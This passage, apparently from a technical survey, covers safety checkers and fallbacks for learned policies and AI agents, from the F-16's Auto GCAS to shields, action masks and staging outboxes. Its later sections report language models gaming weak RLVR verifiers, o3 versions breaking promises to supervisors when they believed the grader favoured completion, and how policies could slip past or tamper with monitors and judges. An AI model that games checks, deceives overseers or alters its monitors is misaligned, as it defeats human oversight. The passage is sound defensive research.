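The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, backs up human pilots. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic voice warned about the altitude and then called "pull up", while the instructor radioed three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

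Flying into terrain causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the current total may be higher. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

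The design ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling. It also stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. To learn when a takeover would annoy pilots, engineers had pilots dive at the ground in 1995 and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

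Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because they could turn it off, but a learned policy must not be able to turn off its fallback. Exceptions are also a risk, because if the fallback never acts during landing, a policy could select the landing configuration and fly into the ground. A designer who copies this system for an untrusted policy has to verify the conditions for each exception independently of the policy.

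Civil aircraft have a similar emergency system that can fly and land the aircraft by itself if the pilot is incapacitated (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Its one recorded real activation since certification in 2020 ended in a safe landing. One success provides almost no information about the failure rate, so confidence in the system has to come mainly from testing and analysis.

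For learned controllers, the evidence comes from case studies and experimental robots. Hsu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose learned fallback keeps it from falling when someone kicks it, and a quadcopter that learns to hover in wind while a computed fallback keeps it safe. These examples show the method can work with learned components, but they don't provide a service record like Auto GCAS's.

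### When to give control back

The safety proof allows the switch to return control to the learned policy as soon as the switching condition holds again. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *unlatched* design. If the policy keeps driving the system towards the limit, control can pass back and forth rapidly. A *latched* design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control when the system is both safe and stable.

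For the braking car, a release condition might require 60 metres of free road instead of 43.2. This prevents rapid switching, but the same policy can approach the limit again. If the policy's behaviour suggests a serious fault, the designer can require a person to inspect it before it regains control. The fallback may then have to finish the job. Hobbs and colleagues call a fallback that does this a *reversionary* controller, and one that only deals with the emergency a *recovery* controller. A reversionary controller takes more work to verify because it has to do more.

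### What a software agent can fall back on

Grosvenor and colleagues apply Simplex to agents that run engineering software. Learned models make proposals, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. For aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% of 100 cases. These figures show that the whole workflow is useful but don't measure how well a fallback takes over. The agent can also repeat a failed simulation, but it couldn't undo an action such as sending an email.

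Stopping is usually a good fallback for a car, but a software agent that stops can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new server and has taken the old site down but not started the new one. If a monitor stops the agent then, the shop stays closed. The fallback has to be a program that reopens the shop, such as a script that restarts the old server.

The recoverable set is then the set of states where this script works. The agent may take a step only if the script would still work afterwards. It may copy the shop's data, but it may not delete the old server's disk unless a tested copy exists elsewhere. Once customers have placed orders on the new server, the script must also bring those orders back, or the fallback will lose them.

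Some services cannot stop, so they need a safe way to keep running. For example, an agent that processes a hospital's supply orders could fall back to fixed code that passes each new order to a member of staff.

What a fallback can do also depends on whether the action has already taken effect:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Discard the edit | Restore the saved version |
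| Delete customer records | Cancel the deletion | Restore a backup, if one exists |
| Pay an invoice | Cancel the payment | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| Send an email | Delete the draft | Send a correction |
| Reveal a password | Block the message | Change the password, although someone may have used it already |

In the last three rows, the result afterwards depends on other people, so no program can guarantee a recovery.

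#### Holding an effect back

*Staging* keeps an action's effect inside a controlled area until a check has finished. An agent might work on a copy of a database, or its emails might wait in an outbox. The delay leaves time to stop the action, just as braking distance leaves room to stop the car. Suppose a monitor scans the outbox once a minute, takes up to four minutes to check a message and needs one more minute to cancel it. Each message must then wait at least six minutes.

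This calculation can fail when the agent is busy. If human reviewers can read 30 messages an hour and the agent writes 200, the backlog grows by 170 an hour. If messages are sent automatically when their time expires, most will go unread, and the agent could slip a harmful one through by writing many others. Messages without a verdict must therefore stay in the outbox, even if this delays useful ones. Staging also has the limit that Ligatti and colleagues found for monitors that hold actions back, because an agent that needs a reply can't continue until its message is sent.

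#### Undoing an effect

*Rollback* returns the system to a saved state. The policy must not be able to change or delete that state, since an agent that controls the backups could leave the recoverable set with one command. Rollback also can't undo effects outside the systems it restores. If an agent wrongly orders 500 chairs, restoring the database removes the record of the order, but the supplier may still deliver the chairs. Restoring yesterday's copy can also erase work other people have done since, so a rollback program needs a "do no harm" requirement too.

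#### Asking a person

Human approval is most useful before an action that has no reliable fallback. The agent has to ask while a refusal is still harmless. In the online shop example, it should ask before the old site goes down, because a refusal when both sites are down leaves the shop closed.

Wan and colleagues distinguish robots that a person watches and takes over from robots that decide when to ask for help. Constant watching takes a lot of human time. A robot that asks for help must do so early enough to prevent a failure, but rarely enough that people can keep up. For a software agent, fixed code should also show the reviewer the actual recipient, amount and text. If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, the check depends on the policy describing the action accurately.

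In a conversation, each message takes effect when the user reads it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes changing a message before it can lead to harm. In its example, a filter changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Such a filter has to predict what the reader will do, which no one can model as reliably as a car's brakes.

### Alarms that depend on someone to act

A monitor that only raises an alarm also depends on someone responding correctly and in time. On the 2016 F-16 flight, the warnings were right, but that response didn't come.

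An alarm also has to come earlier than a switch. Suppose the braking car has an alarm instead of a switch, and a person starts to brake 1.5 seconds after it sounds. If the policy accelerates fully in the meantime, the car covers 33.4 metres, reaches 24.5 metres a second, and then needs another 60 metres to stop. The alarm must therefore sound with at least 93 metres free, more than twice the distance at which the switch acts. Many alarms that early will be unnecessary, and people may start to ignore them.

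In software, whether a monitor can prevent harm or only raise an alarm depends on where it sits. A program that reads an agent's log and stops the agent after a forbidden email can only raise an alarm about that email, because it has already been sent. If the program instead reads the outbox and can delete messages before they are sent, it can prevent the harm. Log monitors are still useful for damage that rollback can repair, and for detecting failed assumptions, such as a backup that no longer restores.

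## Applying the rules during training or inside the network

Most of the checks described so far work with a policy that has finished training. A designer can also apply the rules while the policy is still learning, or build them into the network. Either choice changes what the policy learns, and it may learn to rely on the checker or exploit its mistakes.

### One set of rules in three places

In the comparison by Oswald and colleagues, an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy always controls movement. The verifier, the enforcer and the learner differ in how the agent decides on other actions, such as grasping:

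- The verifier leaves training alone and corrects only the finished policy's choices.
- The enforcer takes over these actions from the first training step. It carries out each one as soon as its preconditions hold, so the policy only has to learn where to go.
- The learner gives the predicates to an extra part of the network and trains that part to choose the actions as the rules would.

Besides the maze and the robot arm, the study includes a taxi that picks up and delivers passengers on a 741-node map of Astoria, New York. The test used 5,000 trips whose endpoints had never been goals in training.

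| Arrangement | Maze: success | Robot arm: steps to reach about 97% success | Taxi: success on unseen trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% | About 250,000 | Not applicable |
| Verifier | 90.0% | About 250,000 | 70.8% |
| Enforcer | 98.2% | About 100,000 | 68.4% |
| Learner | 93.8% | About 100,000 | 64.0% |

In the maze, the agent observes only a 7-by-7 area in front of it and gets a reward only for finishing. The enforcer helps because the right action follows as soon as the policy reaches the right spot. The verifier can't help a policy get to places it never learned to reach. The enforcer's results also varied less, with a spread of 0.3 points compared with 6 to 8 for the other arrangements.

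On the robot arm task, the policy succeeds about 97% of the time without rules, so the rules could only make it learn faster. The taxi task has no baseline without rules, because the policy only drives and the rules supply the pick-ups and drop-offs. The difference between the verifier and the enforcer on this task is within the spread of the results. The learner did worse than both despite six times as much training, and its routes were 11% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 3% and 4% for the other two.

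The enforcer carries out part of the task itself, and Oswald and colleagues designed the rules to help the agent finish, so these gains don't come from blocking alone. A rule that only blocks actions would probably improve learning less, but the study doesn't test one.

Only the verifier and the enforcer guarantee that a covered action is legal, because they evaluate the preconditions every time. The learner's weights only approximate the rules. Training reduces its average error on the states that come up, so in an unusual state its highest-scoring action may be illegal, and nothing would stop it. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

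The study also didn't test a policy that works against the rules. Every policy earned its reward by finishing the task, and the rules helped it do so. Either the verifier or the enforcer would stop a hostile policy from making an illegal grasp, as long as the predicates were right. But the policy would still control the agent's movements, which determine when the preconditions hold. Since the enforcer drops an object as soon as dropping is legal, the policy could choose a route that makes the enforcer drop the object in a harmful place.

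### What a policy learns behind a filter

When a filter replaces an action during training, the designer has to decide what reward to give the rejected proposal. Suppose the water tank holds 95 litres, the policy proposes opening the valve, and the shield keeps it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options.

The first is to punish the proposal. The policy can then learn that opening the valve at 95 litres is a bad idea without ever overfilling the tank. Punishment makes such proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the shield has to stay on after training.

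The second option is to give the proposal the reward earned by the action the shield chose. If keeping the valve closed earned 1 point, then proposing to open it also earns 1 point. Training therefore doesn't favor the safe proposal, and the policy with the highest reward may make many unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on here too.

The second option also hides how far a proposal was from being safe. Take the car from the barrier-filter example, at 20 metres a second and 35 metres from the wall, where the filter requires braking at 4 metres per second squared or more. Proposals to accelerate at 3, hold the speed or brake at 2 all become braking at 4, and all earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a penalty in proportion to the correction:

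$$r' = r - k\,\lVert u - u^{*} \rVert$$

Here $u$ is the proposal, $u^{*}$ is the action the filter carried out, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. The three proposals are 7, 4 and 2 away from the safe action, so the policy can now reduce its penalty by moving towards it.

How much aliasing hurts depends on how the engineer connects the filter to the learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, a second network estimates the value of each proposal, and those estimates may still help guide the policy. If the algorithm treats the filter as the last step of the policy, it calculates how the final action changes with the proposal. In the car example the final action doesn't change, so this learning signal is zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more damage in the second arrangement, but that with suitable penalties it matched or outperformed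 the first in a range of tests.

Some methods don't use a penalty. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, and the policy adapts because the filter changes the effects of its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter stops every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible, a policy trained with it converges to the best policy that respects the safety limits. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained this way learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

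Those results are for the policy and the filter together, with the same filter used in training and deployment. As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so it doesn't cover the policy without the filter.

### When a policy depends on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may do badly without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks and tested each agent with the filter (the "runtime assurance") on and off. One task was to balance a pendulum. The other two were to dock one spacecraft with another, first in two dimensions and then in three, and the filter enforced a speed limit that dropped as the spacecraft got closer.

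The table gives average success for one learning algorithm with one type of override. "Penalty" means the agent lost reward whenever the override stepped in.

| Task and training | Override on | Override off |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, with or without penalty | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty | 89% | 92% |

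Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the override. Even in the 2D task, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. Penalizing use of the override made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. In the docking task, the penalty was 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for success, so an agent that needed the override for 100 steps lost only 0.1. The study leaves open whether a larger penalty would work better.

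The agents that did best without the override had generally trained without it and lost reward for actual violations. Training this way is an option in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. When training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the override with a penalty.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits counting as better. Without the override and its penalty, the average wait fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

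A policy can depend much more on the filter when the filter removes invalid actions before the policy chooses. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One policy scored 45.6 with such a filter, called an *action mask*, and −0.9 without it. Because the mask had always removed the invalid actions, the network had never needed to learn when each action is valid.

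Training without a mask causes a different problem. In Craftax, an agent can descend only at a staircase. Everywhere else, training lowers the probability of trying to descend, and because the network uses the same weights in every state, the probability also falls at staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that after $T$ training steps

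$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid \text{staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the total downward push so far. In their experiment, the probability fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agent did recover, but only after it had visited staircases often enough to relearn the action. This may also be part of the reason why an enforcer that is active from the start helps a policy learn.

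Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training with the mask and teaching the network to predict which actions are valid. When the predictions replaced the true mask, the policy scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which restored most of the performance but did not guarantee that the policy would choose only valid actions.

A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works, but it matters in designs where the filter can stop blocking actions. Examples are the tool-call checks that let a call through when they crash and the water-tank shield that permits everything once its model fails. If that happens, a policy that has learned to propose unsafe actions and rely on the filter to correct them would be more dangerous than one trained without the filter.

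### Layers that make forbidden outputs impossible

A network that has learned a rule may still break it. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) points out that many neurosymbolic methods satisfy constraints only in expectation, so individual outputs can violate them. A hard output layer instead enforces the rule by calculation, whatever the network has learned.

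An action mask is the simplest example. If $z_a$ is the network's score for action $a$, and $\nu(s,a)$ is 1 when the action is valid in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}\,\nu(s,a)}{\sum_j e^{z_j}\,\nu(s,j)}$$

Suppose the network alone would give a forbidden action a probability of 0.5 and two valid actions 0.3 and 0.2. The mask changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Training can't raise the zero, because it doesn't depend on the weights. Chiatti and colleagues give the example of language models restricted to text that fits a given grammar. This restriction can ensure that a tool call is well formed, but not that it names the right recipient.

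A mask is harder to build when an output has many connected parts, such as a route across a grid. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that sets the parts one at a time. In its example, a network classifies a shape by colour, size and form, under the rule that every big or yellow shape is a circle. If the layer has already set the colour to yellow, it allows only "circle" for the form.

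An early choice could leave no valid option for a later one. Suppose a designer adds the rule that small shapes are never circles. A yellow shape must be a circle, so it can't be small, but neither rule mentions both colour and size. Before the network runs, CASPER combines the rules to derive the missing one, that yellow shapes must be big. A shield avoids states with no safe way out in a similar way, but CASPER looks ahead within a single output rather than over time.

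CASPER guarantees only that the most probable value is permitted, and it adjusts the network's probabilities just enough to ensure this. In one example the shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. A program that takes the most probable colour will always get yellow, but one that samples from these probabilities would get a forbidden colour about 60% of the time. An action mask avoids this problem because it gives forbidden values a probability of exactly zero.

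On 30-by-30 grid maps, CASPER always produced a valid path. Approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and the exact methods it was compared with ran out of time. But a valid output can still be wrong. Konathala and colleagues report that 66% of Sudoku boards were correct, compared with 25% for the best alternative that could handle problems of that size.

In practice, a hard output layer is an action filter inside the network. It can give a policy-independent guarantee, but it needs the same assumptions about perception and the rules as a filter outside the network. For the water tank, the designer still has to work out the 93-litre limit. The layer must also meet Anderson's conditions, which is harder when it sits in a file that engineers retrain and copy. For example, exporting the network without its last layer removes the guarantee.

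### Rewarding the policy for passing the check

Penalizing the policy each time the checker intervenes makes the checker's verdict part of the reward. The policy can avoid the penalty by following the rule or by breaking it in a way the checker misses. A robot arm that loses reward whenever a force sensor registers a hard push may learn to be gentle or to push with a part of the arm that has no sensor.

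Language model developers use checkers as rewards on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model for passing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the program checks too little. Its tasks describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A checker that tests only whether the labels are correct accepts this list.

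Helff and colleagues detected this by giving every train and car a new name and checking the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They found lists in the answers of GPT-5 and other models trained with RLVR, but none in the answers of models trained without it. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 lists at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Some answers looked like rules but named individual cars.

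Those models differ in other ways too, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. With the weak checker, the model increasingly gave answers that passed the original test and failed the renamed one. With the stricter checker, the gap between results on the two tests stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the weak checker caused the behaviour.

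#### Why the training record doesn't show the errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such training makes a model worse. Let $p$ be the share of answers the checker accepts, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.40. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

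$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers.

They also prove that the training record can't show whether the checker accepts wrong answers. Two tasks can have the same checker, with every accepted answer right in one task and some wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. No program that relies only on this record can tell the two tasks apart, however detailed the record is.

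The remedy is to get information from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct, and use the results to adjust training. In an experiment with a language model, reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this trend.

Developers can also look for errors in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checker with large numbers of generated inputs and comparing permissive and strict versions. In tests on checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code, simple search and learning methods were enough to exploit realistic bugs, earning high reward despite low correctness.

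#### Learning what the checker wants

A policy may learn something more general than one checker's errors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed.

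Each model then got a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, averaging the results over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was weaker, and sometimes uncertain, on two of the four main task sets.

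These figures don't estimate how often a released model breaks promises. The versions tested had no safety training, o3 is no longer a current model, and the researchers had deliberately given the models false beliefs. But the increase during training points to a risk of using a checker as a reward. A policy that follows a rule because the checker rewards it may stop following the rule when its reasoning indicates that the checker is absent or rewards something else.

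A checker at the boundary still blocks every violation it can detect, whatever the policy has learned. But if the same checker supplied the reward, training could have taught the policy to commit violations that the checker accepts. The designer should therefore keep at least one independent test out of training. Helff and colleagues' renaming test can serve this purpose only while nobody trains on it. Once it becomes part of the reward, the designer needs another way to find the errors it misses.

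## Testing whether a guarantee holds for a more capable policy

The assumptions $A$ behind a guarantee may hold for a weak policy and fail for a stronger one, which can do more. To find the ones at risk, an assessor can write $A$ as a list of separate assumptions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ and ask of each whether any policy could make it false by its own choices. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that might end up behind the checker, an assumption passes the test when

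$$\forall \pi \in \Pi:\ A_i(\pi)$$

If every assumption passes, the guarantee holds for every policy in $\Pi$. If one fails, the guarantee holds only for policies that leave that assumption true, so the assessor needs evidence about how the particular policy behaves. Designers usually want a proof to avoid relying on such evidence.

The shield for the water tank, for example, assumes that no more than 2 litres flow in per second. This assumption passes the test if the pipe is too narrow to carry more, but fails if the policy can also operate a second tap, even one that no policy has ever used.

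The test concerns what a policy can do, so its result doesn't depend on the policy's motives. A policy can break an assumption by accident or because training rewarded the outcome. A new tool can change the result, so engineers have to repeat the test each time they give the agent one.

A designer can often repair an assumption that fails. The simplest repair is to remove the means of making it false, for example by disconnecting the second tap. Another is to add the assumption to the rule, so that the checker blocks any action that would make it false. The proof by induction still works, because the assumption holds at the start and every permitted action keeps it true. Adding brake temperature to the braking car's state was a repair of this kind.

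### Six assumptions and five placements

Most guarantees about hybrid agents need the six assumptions below. Each cell gives the condition under which the assumption holds for every policy. The table has no column for penalties during training because they leave no checker in place when the agent runs.

| Assumption | Action filter | Plan validator | Planner with learned skills | Fallback controller | Hard output layer |
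|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes the checker | If no route bypasses it | If the executor can only follow the plan | No | Only if something limits each step | Only for the network's own output |
| The checker's facts do not come from the policy | For records the policy cannot write | If the rule tests values, not labels | If sensors stay reliable wherever skills lead | If it has its own reliable sensors | If an outside program supplies them |
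| The environment model holds wherever the policy can lead | Not needed for rules about the call alone | For tools with known effects | No | For well-understood machines | Not needed for rules about form |
| The rule covers harmful sequences | If the filter keeps a full history | Within one plan | Between skills only | For the violations it defines | No |
| The policy cannot alter the checker, its rules or its logs | With separate permissions | With separate permissions | With separate permissions | If the policy cannot switch it off | Hard to ensure |
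| A fallback exists | For shields, but often not for tool-call filters | Yes, before the plan starts | Between skills | Yes, inside the recoverable set | If a harmless output always remains |

The guarantee depends on all its assumptions holding at once, so a strong entry in one row cannot make up for a weak entry in another.

#### Every effect passes the checker

For an action filter, the assessor has to list the ways the agent can affect the world. An agent with ten narrow tools has ten, and an engineer can put the filter in front of each tool. But if the agent can run any program, it can do anything a program can do, so the engineer has to check its actions at the level of the operating system or the network, where less of each action's meaning is visible.

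A plan validator meets the condition when an interpreter runs exactly the program the validator approved, but not when a language model carries out the plan, as the violations that remained in Soteria's verified plans suggest. A planner that directs learned skills doesn't meet the condition either, because the motor commands within a skill reach the robot unchecked.

With a fallback controller, the policy's actions go straight to the world, so the proof has to assume a limit on how much can happen before the next check. A car's engine provides such a limit, but a software agent's command can delete a database before the next check. A fallback for a software agent therefore covers only effects that are held in a staging area. A hard output layer controls what the network produces, but not what other programs do with that output.

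#### The checker's facts do not come from the policy

A policy can supply a fact directly, as when Agent-C's agent records the customer's consent itself, or influence a fact by choosing where to go. Wan and colleagues describe a method that plans safe movements from camera images by adding a bound on the learned perception system's error. The bound holds with high probability only near the system's training data. A policy that can take the robot outside that region can therefore invalidate the bound, unless a rule keeps the robot inside and a program can detect when it leaves.

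The facts also become unreliable if engineers train the perception network only to satisfy the rule. Marra and colleagues describe a network that reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, and a checker that tests the sum would find no violation. The network that supplies predicates therefore needs its own labelled data and should not be trained on the policy's reward.

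An action filter is safest when its facts come from records that the policy cannot write. A plan validator needs few facts about the present, but a validator that labels text in the plan as trusted relies on the planner. Checking the value itself, for example against a list of permitted recipients, removes this dependence. For a planner with skills, sensors supply the facts after each skill ends, and a skill can leave an object where the sensors misread it. A fallback controller usually needs the fewest facts. One that brakes a car needs only the speed and free distance, so engineers can use separate sensors to measure them, though those sensors still have to work wherever the policy drives. In a hard output layer, the assumption that the facts are independent of the policy fails if earlier parts of the same network compute the predicates.

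#### The environment model holds wherever the policy can lead

A filter that only compares a tool call with a list needs no model of how the world responds. A shield needs one, but it takes a new reading at every step, so small prediction errors don't accumulate. A fallback controller also takes new readings, and it relies on well-understood mechanisms such as brakes. A plan validator predicts every later state from the first one, so each tool has to work as described for the whole plan. A planner with learned skills doesn't meet this requirement, because the skills can have side effects that its symbolic operators leave out. A hard output layer needs no model if its rule concerns only the form of the output.

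The policy can change the environment without doing anything unusual. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) predicts that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations and advises designers to assume that conditions will shift. In its example, people get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so a safety record from a million earlier miles may no longer apply.

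Bensalem and colleagues point out that in the classical form of such guarantees, any violation of an assumption removes the guarantee entirely. They propose contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This is straightforward for the braking car. If the brakes are 5% weaker than the model assumes, the car needs about 2.2 metres more to stop from 20.3 metres a second, and a margin of that size covers the error. But the method needs a measure of how far behaviour has departed from the model, and they know of none for the meaning of a language model's plans, where an error as small as one wrong letter in an email address can make an action unsafe.

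#### The rule covers harmful sequences

The theorem holds without this assumption because it guarantees only that traces satisfy the rule, but the designer needs the assumption to conclude that harm won't occur. Several permitted steps can add up to a harmful result, and a policy that plans further ahead can combine more of them.

An action filter can cover sequences if it keeps a history. That history has to include other runs and other copies of the agent when harm can build up across them. A plan validator examines a whole plan, but two valid plans can still be harmful together. A planner with skills controls the order of the skills but not the movements within them. A fallback controller's recoverable set excludes every sequence that makes a defined violation unavoidable, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody defined. A hard output layer constrains one output at a time. If a program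 outside the network updates the layer from the agent's history, the design becomes an action filter.

Sequences can also run through several agents. Bensalem and colleagues warn that one agent can lead another to a false conclusion with messages that contain no openly malicious instructions. They suggest an extra layer that traces each instruction an agent receives back to a verified person.

#### The policy cannot alter the checker, its rules or its logs

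This extends the reference monitor's tamper-proof condition from the check itself to the files it depends on. Logs belong on the list because a rule about history gives the wrong answer if the recorded history is wrong.

Filters, validators and planners can run as separate programs, under accounts that the policy cannot use. The first plan a validator checks carries the least risk because the agent has not yet acted, but by the time of a later plan, the agent's actions may have changed something. A fallback controller needs the same separation, and the policy must have no way to turn it off, including through exceptions for special situations. A hard output layer is the most exposed because it usually shares a file with the weights that engineers retrain and copy.

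The condition also applies to future versions. If a company has coding agents maintain the checker, and the policy is one of them, the policy is allowed to access the checker's code.

#### A fallback exists

A checker that refuses an action needs a safe fallback. This is easiest to provide for a plan validator, which rejects a plan before the agent has acted on it. That is no longer true once the agent replans in the middle of a job.

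A shield looks far enough ahead to always keep a safe action available. Most filters on tool calls don't, so a policy can reach a state where continuing and stopping both do harm. A planner can stop or replan between skills, but stopping mid-skill may make the robot drop what it is carrying. A fallback controller has a safe response everywhere in its recoverable set but no guarantee outside it. A hard output layer needs at least one output, such as "do nothing", that is always valid and harmless.

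This assumption probably gets harder to meet as policies improve, because people give more capable agents longer jobs. An agent that reorganises a company's accounts over a week passes through many more half-finished states than one that answers a single request.

### Selection against an imperfect checker

Where no program can decide a predicate exactly, designers often use a learned judge with a low error rate. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of bad actions, and its errors are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ bad actions gets through is

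$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

which is 63% for 100 bad actions and 99% for 500. To keep it below 1% for 500 bad actions, the judge's error rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, an assessor would have to submit about 150,000 bad actions without a single miss.

An exact check replaces 0.01 with zero, so the result is zero for any $n$. But it always misses bad actions of a kind that the rule leaves out.

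A learned judge's errors also tend to cluster instead of being independent. Let $D(k)$ be the share of bad actions of kind $k$ in the test data, and let $e(k)$ be the judge's error rate on that kind. The test measures the average,

$$\bar{e} = \sum_k D(k)\, e(k) \ \le\ \max_k e(k)$$

If a judge always catches 99 kinds of bad action and always misses one, its average error rate is 1% when all 100 kinds are equally common. If a policy's bad actions are all of the missed kind, the error rate is 100%. Training can push a policy toward the missed kind even if the policy has no plan to deceive the judge. When completed tasks are rewarded and blocked actions earn no reward, the kinds of bad action that get through become more frequent. The judge's error rate on a capable policy is therefore closer to its maximum across kinds than to its average.

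An audit of approved actions doesn't solve this either, because its result also depends on the policy. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good actions and 1% of bad ones. If 1% of a policy's proposals are bad, about 1 approved action in 9,400 is bad. If half of a new policy's proposals are bad, the figure rises to about 1 in 96, although the judge hasn't changed.

Statistical calibration has a similar limit. Wan and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, which puts a margin of error around any predictor's output. Engineers run the predictor on cases with known outcomes, record its errors, and use, say, the 95th percentile of those errors as the margin. About 95% of later outcomes fall within it, provided the new cases come from the same pool as the old ones. Training a policy against the predictor changes the pool, so the 95% no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that developers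 must re-estimate a system's safety probabilities from new runs whenever they update or replace the language model.

A second judge helps if the two judges make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts fail independently, each at a rate of at most $1/n$, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Two independent judges that each miss 1% of bad actions would together miss 0.01%. If both use the same language model, the same text may mislead both, and together they could still miss close to 1%. Using different models helps only in part, because leading models share much of their training data, as Bensalem and colleagues point out.

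For layers that check different requirements, Bensalem and colleagues give a bound that doesn't assume independence. If three layers meet their requirements with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

$$\Pr(\text{all three hold}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

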